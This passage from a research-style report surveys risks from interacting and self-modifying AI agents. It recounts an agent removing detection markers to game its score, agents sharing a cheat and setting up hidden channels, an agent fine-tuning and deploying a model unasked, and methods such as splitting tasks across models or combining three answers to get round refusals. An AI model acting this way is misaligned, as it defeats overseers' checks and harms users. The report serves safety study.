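In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. He thinks they differed so widely because people imagined different outcomes. Some might expect a stronger version of today's AI, others machines that build factories and send out space probes, and others systems that think in ways people cannot follow. Someone who expects a stronger version of today's AI might reasonably put d below 1/2, while someone who expects systems people cannot follow might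 put it far above 1.

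## Arguments for treating coordination between agents as a high risk

Whereas self-modification can make a safety test out of date, coordination can make it incomplete. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together. In one experiment, a model trained on American driving rules pulled right for emergency vehicles and a model trained on Indian rules pulled left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training.
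- Conflict: agents with different goals reach an outcome that leaves some of them worse off than necessary. In tests with shared resources such as a fishing lake, even the most advanced models exhausted the resource in nearly half of all cases.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in local markets with only two competitors.

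Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents can pursue their own goals more effectively.

The same work lists seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to these failures.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not, which allows deception and failed bargains |
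| Network effects | A small change in a few agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves |
| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour agents with undesirable traits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops, as in the 2010 "flash crash" on financial markets |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats that they cannot withdraw |
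| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents open new ways to attack and to be attacked |

### Safe models in unsafe combinations

Developers usually test whether their own model will carry out a harmful task. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that a model can pass such a test and still supply most of the skill an attacker needs. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless-looking parts of the task to a strong model with good safeguards, and the easy but plainly malicious parts to a weak model with poor safeguards.

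In one experiment, the task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, never succeeded alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B, the weak model, rarely refused but succeeded only about 3% of the time. Together they succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. Splitting the task into steps and giving them all to either model alone almost never worked, so the improvement came from combining the two.

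These models are long out of date, and another model, GPT-4, judged the results. The gain also varied widely between pairs. Claude 3 Opus raised one weak model's success rate from about 24% to 50%, but another's only from zero to 4%. Even so, the mechanism requires only that one model have a skill the other lacks, whichever models are used.

Testing one model at a time misses this because testers look for a request that leads the model to produce something harmful. In the experiment, the strong model received only harmless requests and gave only harmless answers, so training it to refuse more reliably would not have helped. A model's danger therefore depends partly on which other models an attacker can get. If a competitor releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, an older model may become more useful to criminals even though nobody has changed it.

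The experiment is evidence about misuse rather than about agents combining of their own accord, because a person planned the division of labour in advance or set up a procedure for it. Jones and colleagues compared pairs of models with single models, but not with a competent programmer who has a search engine. They accept that an attacker who could do the job unaided gains nothing from the combination, and they expect the danger to be greatest where the attacker wants to automate the work or where the task is beyond any human.

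### Harm without an attacker

A group can also cause harm when nobody intends it and every member works as designed. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, calls behaviour "emergent" if it arises from interaction and nobody could deduce it from the components. The study adds that a system can behave badly even when each component behaves well, so people have to judge the effects at the level of the system.

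Two scenarios illustrate the risk of coordination between agents. In the first, AI agents trade electricity on a smart grid, and their trading produces herding, volatile prices and tacit collusion. Herding might start, for example, if 10,000 household agents each waited for the cheapest hour to charge a car. Each would serve its owner well, but together they could overload the grid. In the second scenario, agents assess people who apply for social welfare. According to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, the separate assessments gradually form a persistent score that affects who gets services, although no agent had the task of creating one.

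The Fraunhofer scenarios are constructed, so they show how such harm could arise but not how likely it is. Older technologies give some reason to take them seriously. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that minor failures in complex, tightly connected systems can interact unpredictably and cause disaster, even when each part seems to be working. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* compares the EU AI Act's focus on individual models with regulation before the financial crisis, when supervisors examined individual banks but not the financial system.

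Small errors can also build up along a chain of agents. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then tested how well it could answer factual questions from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Accuracy fell by an average of roughly 6% per rewrite, a loss an assessor might accept in a tool that rewrites an article once.

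In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center expects harm from "swarms of relatively low-risk agents" that may become dangerous only collectively and over time. The TrustX rubric could miss such a swarm, because it rates a group only by its riskiest member.

The weakness of this argument is that "the whole may differ from its parts" is true of almost any system, including a group of people. It gives assessors a reason to test groups of agents, but not to expect a catastrophe from any particular group. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced agents had formed a collective that posed an obvious risk. The later attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is such a case.

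There is less evidence for the most ambitious version of the idea, in which human-level general intelligence arises from a network of specialised agents rather than a single model. Five Google DeepMind researchers call this "Patchwork AGI". They consider it plausible because agents can divide a hard problem and check one another's work, and because several specialists may cost less than one general model. But they acknowledge that there is no convincing evidence of such a system yet, according to a Russian news report, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026).

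### Many attempts and one success

Combining models as Jones and colleagues did gives no advantage if the models are all copies of one another. Large numbers of copies can still be dangerous because they make many attempts and can share whatever works.

Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw in some software. If 1,000 agents search independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 63%.

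Sharing does not change that figure, but it greatly increases the expected number of agents that can use the flaw. Without sharing, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. With full sharing, either all 1,000 agents know about the flaw or none do, so the expected number is 1,000 × 0.632 = 632. Shutting down the one agent that found the flaw may solve the problem if agents don't share, but not if the other 999 already know about it.

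Sharing makes an even greater difference when a task needs several discoveries. If an attack requires three flaws, each as hard to find as the first, the chance that at least one of 1,000 agents working separately finds all three is about one in a million. If the agents pool what they find, only one agent has to find each flaw, and the group's chance of finding all three is 0.632³, or about 25%. Defenders who use agents to find and repair flaws benefit from sharing in the same way, which is why this ability is dual use.

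The 63% figure assumes that the searches are independent, but copies of one model have the same weights, so with similar instructions they tend to try the same things and overlook the same things. To see how much this matters, suppose the 1,000 agents fall into groups whose members always succeed or fail together.

| Independent groups among 1,000 agents | Chance that anyone finds the flaw | Expected number that know it, without sharing | Expected number that know it, with full sharing |
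|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 632 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1 | 95 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, a thousand copies are no better at finding the flaw than one. Real copies usually fall between the extremes, because a model's output is partly random and agents that have seen different files or notes will try different things.

Similarity between agents is also dangerous because it can make them fail at the same time. If 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of misreading an instruction on a given day and fail independently, about one will misread an instruction that day, and it is practically impossible that all of them will. If they always fail together, most days pass without errors, but on about one day in 1,000 every agent makes the same mistake. Hammond and colleagues expect such correlated failures to become a larger concern if most agents run on a few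 similar models.

Agents that coordinate can do better than independent ones by avoiding duplicated work. Suppose a flaw is in one of 1,000 files, and each of 1,000 agents can open one file and will notice the flaw if it is there. If each agent picks a file at random, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 63%. If the agents divide the files among themselves, the chance rises to 100%. They could still miss the flaw if they shared a blind spot, because the agent that opened the right file might not recognise it.

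OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. In September 2026 the company announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. The article describes swarms as a way to turn more computing power into better results, "at least up to a point", and warns that they may be prone to groupthink.

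Communication takes time, which is one reason for that limit. If 1,000 agents each post one message and each message takes half a minute to deal with, every agent would spend more than eight hours on the other 999. A group can reduce this time by appointing coordinators or dividing into teams, but then information passes through more agents and may arrive late or distorted. Hammond and colleagues also note that agents may have no time to communicate when they must act in a split second.

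These difficulties weaken the argument mainly for long projects in which each agent's work depends on everyone else's, where they are a serious obstacle. They hardly matter when an agent shares a working exploit or a way to cheat, because it can do so in a single message.

### When a habit spreads

In the sharing example, one message reached every agent at once. A habit or an error can also spread gradually, from agent to agent, even if it begins with only one. Let R be the average number of other agents to which each affected agent passes the habit before someone corrects or resets it:

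R = agents reached × chance that each adopts the habit

The habit tends to grow if R is above 1 and to die out if R is below 1. Suppose each affected agent sends its method to five others, each of which has a 30% chance of adopting it. R is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, and after ten rounds the habit has reached about 171 agents on average, including the first. If the chance of adoption is 15%, R is 0.75, and the expected total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 agents, however long the process continues.

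The growth slows as the group runs out of unaffected agents. With R = 1.5, each affected agent reaches fewer than one new agent on average once more than a third of the group has the habit. Even a habit with R above 1 may disappear if the first few agents happen not to pass it on.

Shared memory can push R (the average number of agents each adopter persuades) above 1 even when agents are hard to influence. If 1,000 agents read the same note and only 1% adopt its advice, the note persuades ten agents. If each of them then writes a similar note with the same effect, R is 10. A single entry in a shared database can therefore be more dangerous than the same text in a private message.

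When R stays well above 1, the size of the group offers little protection. If the number of agents with a habit doubles every round, the habit reaches 1,000 agents in about ten rounds and a million in about 20. Hammond and colleagues describe an attack on a network of up to a million agents in which one manipulated image carried instructions that overrode an agent's safeguards. The agents passed the instructions on during ordinary interactions, and the number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size.

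Tests of a single agent measure how often it starts a bad habit by itself, but R depends on how readily it picks up the habit from others. An agent that cheats unprompted once in 10,000 runs looks safe, but if 10,000 such agents each ran once, on average one would cheat, and R determines how many others would copy it.

Copies of the same model may also influence one another unusually strongly. The forum post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that OpenAI's agents came to see themselves as members of a collective partly because they read a message board full of posts by other agents that saw themselves that way. It predicts that this effect will be stronger between instances of the same model. This is a hypothesis about one incident, but if it is right, copies' similarity helps them spread the methods they find, even though it makes them worse at finding new ones.

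### Agents that check one another

Connections between AI systems can spread warnings about a bad habit as well as the habit itself, so some people regard a large number of interacting systems as a safeguard. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI and that people should use their AIs to check each other's. He says he would reconsider if he believed that a single model could pose a material risk of extinction.

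The value of such checks depends on how independent the checkers' errors are. If each checker catches 90% of faults, three independent checkers miss one fault in 1,000 (0.1³), while three copies that all miss the same faults still let through one in ten. Naam's proposal to use AIs from different sources is therefore stronger on this point than having copies of one model review each other.

Oversight also depends on the checking system reporting what it finds. Many proposals for supervising advanced AI rely on one system to oversee or challenge another, but Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of how well these proposals would withstand collusion between the systems.

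There is some evidence that agents will check one another without being told to. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematical conjectures and gave them a message board, a shared knowledge base and private messages. Some of the agents found a way to cheat and shared it. Others audited the fraudulent proofs, warned their peers, organised boycotts, filed complaints and proposed fixes, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*. The researchers concluded that removing agents' legitimate channels only encourages them to set up hidden ones, and recommended channels that people can monitor and audit.

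Communication between agents is therefore a poor measure of danger by itself. Cutting it off would reduce R only if the agents could not find another channel, and it would also silence the agents that object. But the objectors in this experiment began objecting after the cheat had started to spread, and some exploits need to work only once.

### The environment that agents share

Honest agents may stop objecting if objecting puts them at a disadvantage. In the Noema magazine essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and only the ten that carry on return with fish, so fewer captains may turn back on the next trip.

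Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose joint behaviour is unpredictable even if each agent is aligned, meaning that it acts in accordance with human values. They are concerned because aligned agents are not necessarily aligned as a group, and because no real environment will contain only aligned agents. They agree that safer agents make a safer environment, but want people to invest as seriously in the rules and incentives that govern how agents interact.

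Captains with the same character may behave very differently depending on their environment. If one in ten of the captains who obey the warning starts ignoring it after each trip, the number who obey falls from 90 to below 50 after six trips. But if a catch is worth $1,000 and the fine for ignoring a warning is $20,000, carrying on no longer pays when the chance of being fined is above 5%.

The comparison fits less well when one company runs all the agents in a group, because the company can rewrite their instructions, change what it rewards or turn them off. A harbourmaster has no such control over independent captains. The essay's argument is most persuasive for open markets and websites, where agents with different owners meet and nobody has authority over all of them. There, making one company's agents more scrupulous might simply move business to its rivals.

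*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a system that monitors agents while they run, states explicit norms, and uses prizes and sanctions to change the agents' incentives. In their work on Patchwork AGI, Google DeepMind researchers suggest dividing networks of agents into isolated segments and stopping suspicious interactions automatically. They would also give each agent a lasting cryptographic identity tied to an accountable owner, and keep a verifiable record of its important actions.

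The researchers acknowledge that this infrastructure does not yet exist at the necessary scale. People can copy or forge identifiers, and monitoring every interaction may cost too much. In the fishing example, a $20,000 fine no longer deters a captain if forged identities reduce the chance of being caught to 4%.

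## Experiments on agents that change themselves

Experiments on self-modification test whether agents can improve themselves, whether they change themselves without being asked, and whether the changes make them less safe. Answering one of these questions reveals little about the others. For example, building a system that successfully rewrites its own code shows that this is possible, but not whether an ordinary office agent would try it. The answers also depend on which part of itself the agent changes, such as its notes or its weights.

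### Agents that edit their notes

The February 2026 version of Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), includes a study of agents that rewrite their own instructions. The researchers ran agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model run commands, edit files and browse the web on its owner's computer. An OpenClaw agent keeps its core instructions in a file called SOUL, which it can edit.

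The four models behind the agents differed in how readily they rewrote their SOUL files. The more advanced models did so in response to posts they read, with MiniMax-M2.1 especially active, while weaker models read the posts but left their files alone. The starting instructions also mattered, because agents whose original file included instructions to put security first and verify everything mostly left it unchanged.

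The researchers tested whether the changes made agents less safe using prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that an agent will read. They built 12 pages that looked like part of the agents' own platform and 18 imitations of outside sites, such as banks and email services. The hidden commands were to hand over secrets or do other things the agent's owner had not authorised.

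| Model | Attacks that worked with the original file | Attacks that worked with the self-modified file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

No model became easier to attack, but three of the four differences were only one to three cases, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also gave all four models the same SOUL file, which a MiniMax agent had rewritten. MiniMax was already the hardest of the four to fool, so the other models were using a file written by a more careful agent. The result is good evidence that this one self-written file did no harm, but much weaker evidence that agents stay safe when each rewrites its own.

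Liu, Yu and colleagues think the agents became more cautious because of what they read on the forum Moltbook. Of its 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety and 12 discussed attacks, and the researchers suspect that people had interfered with the forum's content. A forum full of bad advice might have made the agents less cautious.

The study also found that OpenClaw agents stored what they learned in six forms: their working context, new text files, logs, Python code, the SOUL file and files of skills. An operator has to check all six to know what an agent has learned, and an attacker can plant something in any of them. The attack rates do not reflect this drawback. The safety comparison covered only SOUL, because the researchers found changes to the other forms hard to reproduce.

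### Memories that make agents less safe

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less reassuring result. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong unintentionally and without an attacker.

In one experiment, a coding agent worked for three rounds on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and saved the strategies it found useful. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change. The researchers then asked the agent for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining 25% of requests made with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced the harmful result.

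In another experiment, the researchers gave seven models memories of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each memory recorded what an agent had done and how people had rated it. The models tended to repeat whatever had earned high ratings, even where it made no sense. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of the 40 cases, while none of them did so without the memories.

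The researchers wrote those memories by hand, so the 71.8% measures how models respond to misleading experience, not how often they acquire it. They also ran a simulation in which a customer service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behaviour on ten test questions stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund and had concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The simulation covered one scenario with one model, but it suggests that an assessor who tested the agent at round 50 would have had no warning of the decline.

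When Shao and colleagues told the models to treat memories as references and make their own decisions, the rate of unsafe actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

### Why the results on memory differ

Several people worked on both studies, so they do not come from opposing groups. The 2026 report repeats the 40 memory cases with 11 more recent models, and ten of them became less safe in at least three of the four areas. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses with or without the memories.

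MiniMax-M2.1 took part in both halves of the 2026 report, which makes the contrast easier to interpret.

| Test of MiniMax-M2.1 | What the memory came from | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands and fake sites | Two days of forum posts | 3% | 0% |
| Sales | Past actions and their ratings | 50% | 100% |
| Customer service | Past actions and their ratings | 0% | 100% |
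| Medicine | Past actions and their ratings | 0% | 70% |
| Finance | Past actions and their ratings | 0% | 30% |

The results most likely differ because the agents learned different lessons from their memories and the tests measured different things. An agent that has read a lot about scams may become suspicious of strange web pages. An agent that has seen refunds earn praise will offer more refunds. Suspicion of strange web pages does not stop an agent from giving away its employer's money, so both results can be true of the same model.

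Nobody has yet given the refund cases to agents that had spent two days on Moltbook, or the fake bank test to agents with memories of high ratings. Swapping the tests this way would show whether a change that makes an agent safer in one respect makes it less safe in another.

In both studies, the damage or benefit came from the content of the notes. A person who wrote the same notes into an agent's memory would presumably have had the same effect, as happened in the 40 cases. Self-modification adds the risk that nobody reads the notes before the agent acts on them. Warnings in the prompt are a poor substitute for reading the notes. In the 2026 tests, a warning cut GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100% to zero but left them at 100% in customer service, and two other models became less safe in sales when warned.

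### Agents that build their own tools

At the next level, agents change their scaffolds. A common change is to write a small program for one job and save it for later. In one example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

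The researchers set up 25 cases in which an agent created a tool for a harmless job and then faced a similar but more sensitive job. Eight models handled the second job unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In the 2026 tests, the rate for individual models ranged from 24% to 56%. Liu, Yu and colleagues report that the rate was zero before self-modification. This is true almost by definition, because they counted only unsafe reuse of a stored tool, and an agent with no stored tools cannot reuse one. A better comparison would be with an agent that writes a new tool for each job, which might make many of the same mistakes.

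Agents were also bad at rejecting malicious software written by other people. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular projects, and the best of six models refused to turn them into tools only 7.3% of the time. In the 2026 version of this test, a warning reduced the failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 86% to 3%, but those of ByteDance's Doubao model only from 88% to 83%. This is a danger for agents that collect tools, but it looks more like a failure to check code than a gradual loss of good behaviour, since an agent that had never changed itself might accept the same code.

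Stronger evidence of a loss of safety comes from AFlow, a system that searches for the best way to arrange several calls to a model. After 20 rounds of optimising for programming scores, the system refused 5.6% of requests for harmful code, down from 36.3%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The winning arrangement looked innocuous. It produced three answers independently and combined them, tending to favour the most detailed one. This could remove most refusals. If each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the combining step always prefers an answer that is not one, the system refuses only when all three answers are refusals. If the three are independent, that happens 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. Nobody had to teach the model anything harmful, because the optimiser only had to select three attempts over one when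 they worked better.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AFlow rearranges an agent from outside. In the best-known experiment with agents that rewrite their own code, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with tests. Their system begins with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats four steps:

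1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test attempts, propose an improvement and write it into its code, producing a new agent.
3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks used in the experiment, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best.

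The improvements carried over to other models and to another benchmark. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the changes on SWE-bench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting score, although it had not evolved on that benchmark.

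Two comparisons show that self-modification contributed to these gains. In one, the original agent made every change, so the agent writing the changes never improved, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent, so a bad change held back every later agent.

Part of the headline gain on Polyglot was luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select agents but 30.7% on the full set. Choosing the highest scorer from a large group tends to produce such a drop, because some of that agent's advantage comes from happening to do well on the selection tasks. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The underlying models and the rules for choosing parents never changed.

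Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran all the agents in isolated environments, recorded every change and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But the scores that drove the process measured only programming. The researchers warn that such a loop could amplify bad behaviour that its benchmark doesn't measure, and AFlow is a small example of this problem.

### Gaming the score

The researchers then gave the system a different goal, which was to use tools properly without faking their results, and one agent cheated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out the results of a software test that it had never run. To detect this, the researchers added markers to the log whenever an agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding such fabrications and using its tools properly.

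Over 150 rounds, one agent partly fixed the fault and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the detector could not catch made-up results even if the model was still producing them.

This was reward hacking by self-modification, and it bears on both the second and third questions. The researchers had asked the agent to modify itself, but not to disable the check. It did so even though they had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they observed more cheating when they left the code visible. The agent did not need a plan to deceive anyone, because a process that keeps whatever scores well will keep a broken detector if one arises.

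The case comes from an exploratory experiment that scored each agent on only three tasks, so it gives no useful estimate of how often this happens. But it shows why an assessor cannot treat a rising score as evidence of improvement when the agent can access part of the system that produces the score.

### Systems that change how they improve

Several later systems build on this work. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

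The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. It could still get better at improving itself because both its tasks and its self-modifications were programming. That does not hold for other kinds of task, since an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not thereby get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most important successor, combines the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into one program, all of which the agent can edit.

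The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* gives the main results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Starting agent | After self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (Polyglot) | 0.084 | 0.267 |
| Predicting whether a conference accepts a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Designing rewards to train a walking robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

The programming gain is about the same as the original system's. The jump in paper review is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that guessed between "accept" and "reject" would score well above zero. The first agent probably gave no usable answers. A fairer comparison is with an existing reviewing system, which scored 0.630.

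More significantly, the part of the program that makes changes also produced better agents when the researchers moved it to a new task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. It had previously evolved on paper review and robotics, and had added features such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. The researchers traced nearly all of the benefit to this part and almost none to the part that does the tasks.

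This meets a stricter definition of recursive self-improvement than the original system did, because the procedure for making changes also changed. It does not show the acceleration that the amplification argument requires. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the models, tasks and scoring stayed fixed.

Companies have begun to use similar loops in development. The Chinese company MiniMax had its M2.7 model try to improve a model's programming performance for more than 100 rounds without help, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. In each round, M2.7 analysed failures, changed code and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax reports a 30% gain on its internal tests, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what its engineers would have achieved in the same time.

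### Models that alter their own weights

Weights are much harder to edit directly than a scaffold, because the individual numbers have no obvious meaning. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion weights managed to edit them without any training. According to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model received its own weights, graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a workspace for writing Python. It could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it.

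In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised the model's score on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another added 4.0 points, and the third added 0.5, which could be chance. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves, which suggests this ability appears only above a certain level of general competence. The researchers recommend that a person approve every model made this way.

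One model produced a larger improvement by editing another. Researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra change 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But Astra was repairing a known fault in a model thousands of times smaller than itself. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra probably learned the technique from earlier experiments by humans in its training data. Astra's success is therefore weak evidence that it could improve its own weights.

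Conventional training is a more established way to change an agent. In *SIA-W*, an agent first improves its scaffold, and reinforcement learning then adjusts its weights based on its task results. On a test of classifying legal charges, the agent scored 16 percentage points higher with both methods than with scaffold changes alone.

Training of this kind can weaken a model's safeguards even when the material is harmless. Shao and colleagues found that all the models they studied that set themselves programming problems and learned from solving them became less safe. In the two models they tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden change in the customer service agent. An agent that had trained itself to use a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

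Extra safety training reversed little of the decline in safety. For one model, it raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. These before-and-after comparisons cannot show whether the decline came from the model choosing its own material or simply from more training on programming. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model for just as long on similar problems that people had chosen.

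### A model replaced without instructions

In all these experiments on weights, people set up the process that made the changes. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, tests whether an agent would change a model's weights without being asked. The security company used one copy of an open model to power a coding agent and another copy to power an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain English into "kelp", a query language that Irregular had invented, and at first it got every test query wrong.

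According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the agent was told that users kept getting wrong answers to kelp queries and asked to make sure the application could handle them. The instructions did not mention training or replacing a model. The agent attributed the problem to the shared model, fine-tuned it and put the new version into service. The application and any later copies of the agent then ran on the new weights.

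Whether agents did this depended on their abilities and their surroundings:

- Access to the model's weights and to training tools made agents more likely to propose fine-tuning.
- A clear way to fix the application's own code made them less likely to propose it.
- Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

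Fine-tuning is a normal way to teach a model a language it has never seen, and the agent's later copies changed only because they shared a model with the application, so the experiment does not suggest that the agent wanted to change itself. The agent resembles Everitt and colleagues' "ignorant" agent, which may alter itself without taking the consequences into account. Irregular had also given the agent access to everything it needed, including the means to deploy a new model. Few companies give a maintenance agent that much access today, so the result does not show how common the behaviour is in practice. This setup may become more common as more companies run open models on their own computers and use one model for several jobs.

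The retraining also had consequences for safety. Irregular had planted six invented pieces of sensitive information in the material that the agent used for training. Without access to the original data, the new model could reproduce three of them: a fake access key, an email address and a home address. Deleting the source files would therefore not have removed the information. In another test, the agent's retraining removed a restriction that the model had learned earlier.

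The copies shared one set of weights, so these changes affected every service and agent running on the model. Earlier safety tests no longer applied, and a new test of kelp queries alone would have shown only an improvement.

Irregular points out that training a model and deploying one may each be legitimate engineering tasks, but together they let an agent make a lasting change that nobody separately approved. The company recommends that operators decide in advance whether an agent may modify a model at all, and that they evaluate and approve any new version. An operator could let the agent train a replacement model but not deploy it, which would give the operator a chance to test the replacement before any user or later agent depended on it.

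## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

Developers' self-improvement thresholds concern how far AI speeds up the research behind the next generation of models. This is much larger than fine-tuning a model for one application, as Irregular's agent did, which is ordinary engineering. Outside researchers study the speedup by giving AI systems research problems and comparing the results with those of human experts. These tests cover small problems, but they are easier to interpret than the figures AI companies publish on how their own staff use AI. The companies' figures describe real research, but it is hard to tell from them how much AI speeds up the work.

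### Choosing experiments

AI experiments use expensive computing power, so a researcher who chooses experiments well gets more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning existing models. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits, and took the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

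If the best expert takes 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model matches it after 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, however long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months both before and after that date. Both trends are possible because scores on such problems tend to rise quickly and then level off, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner without going far beyond it.

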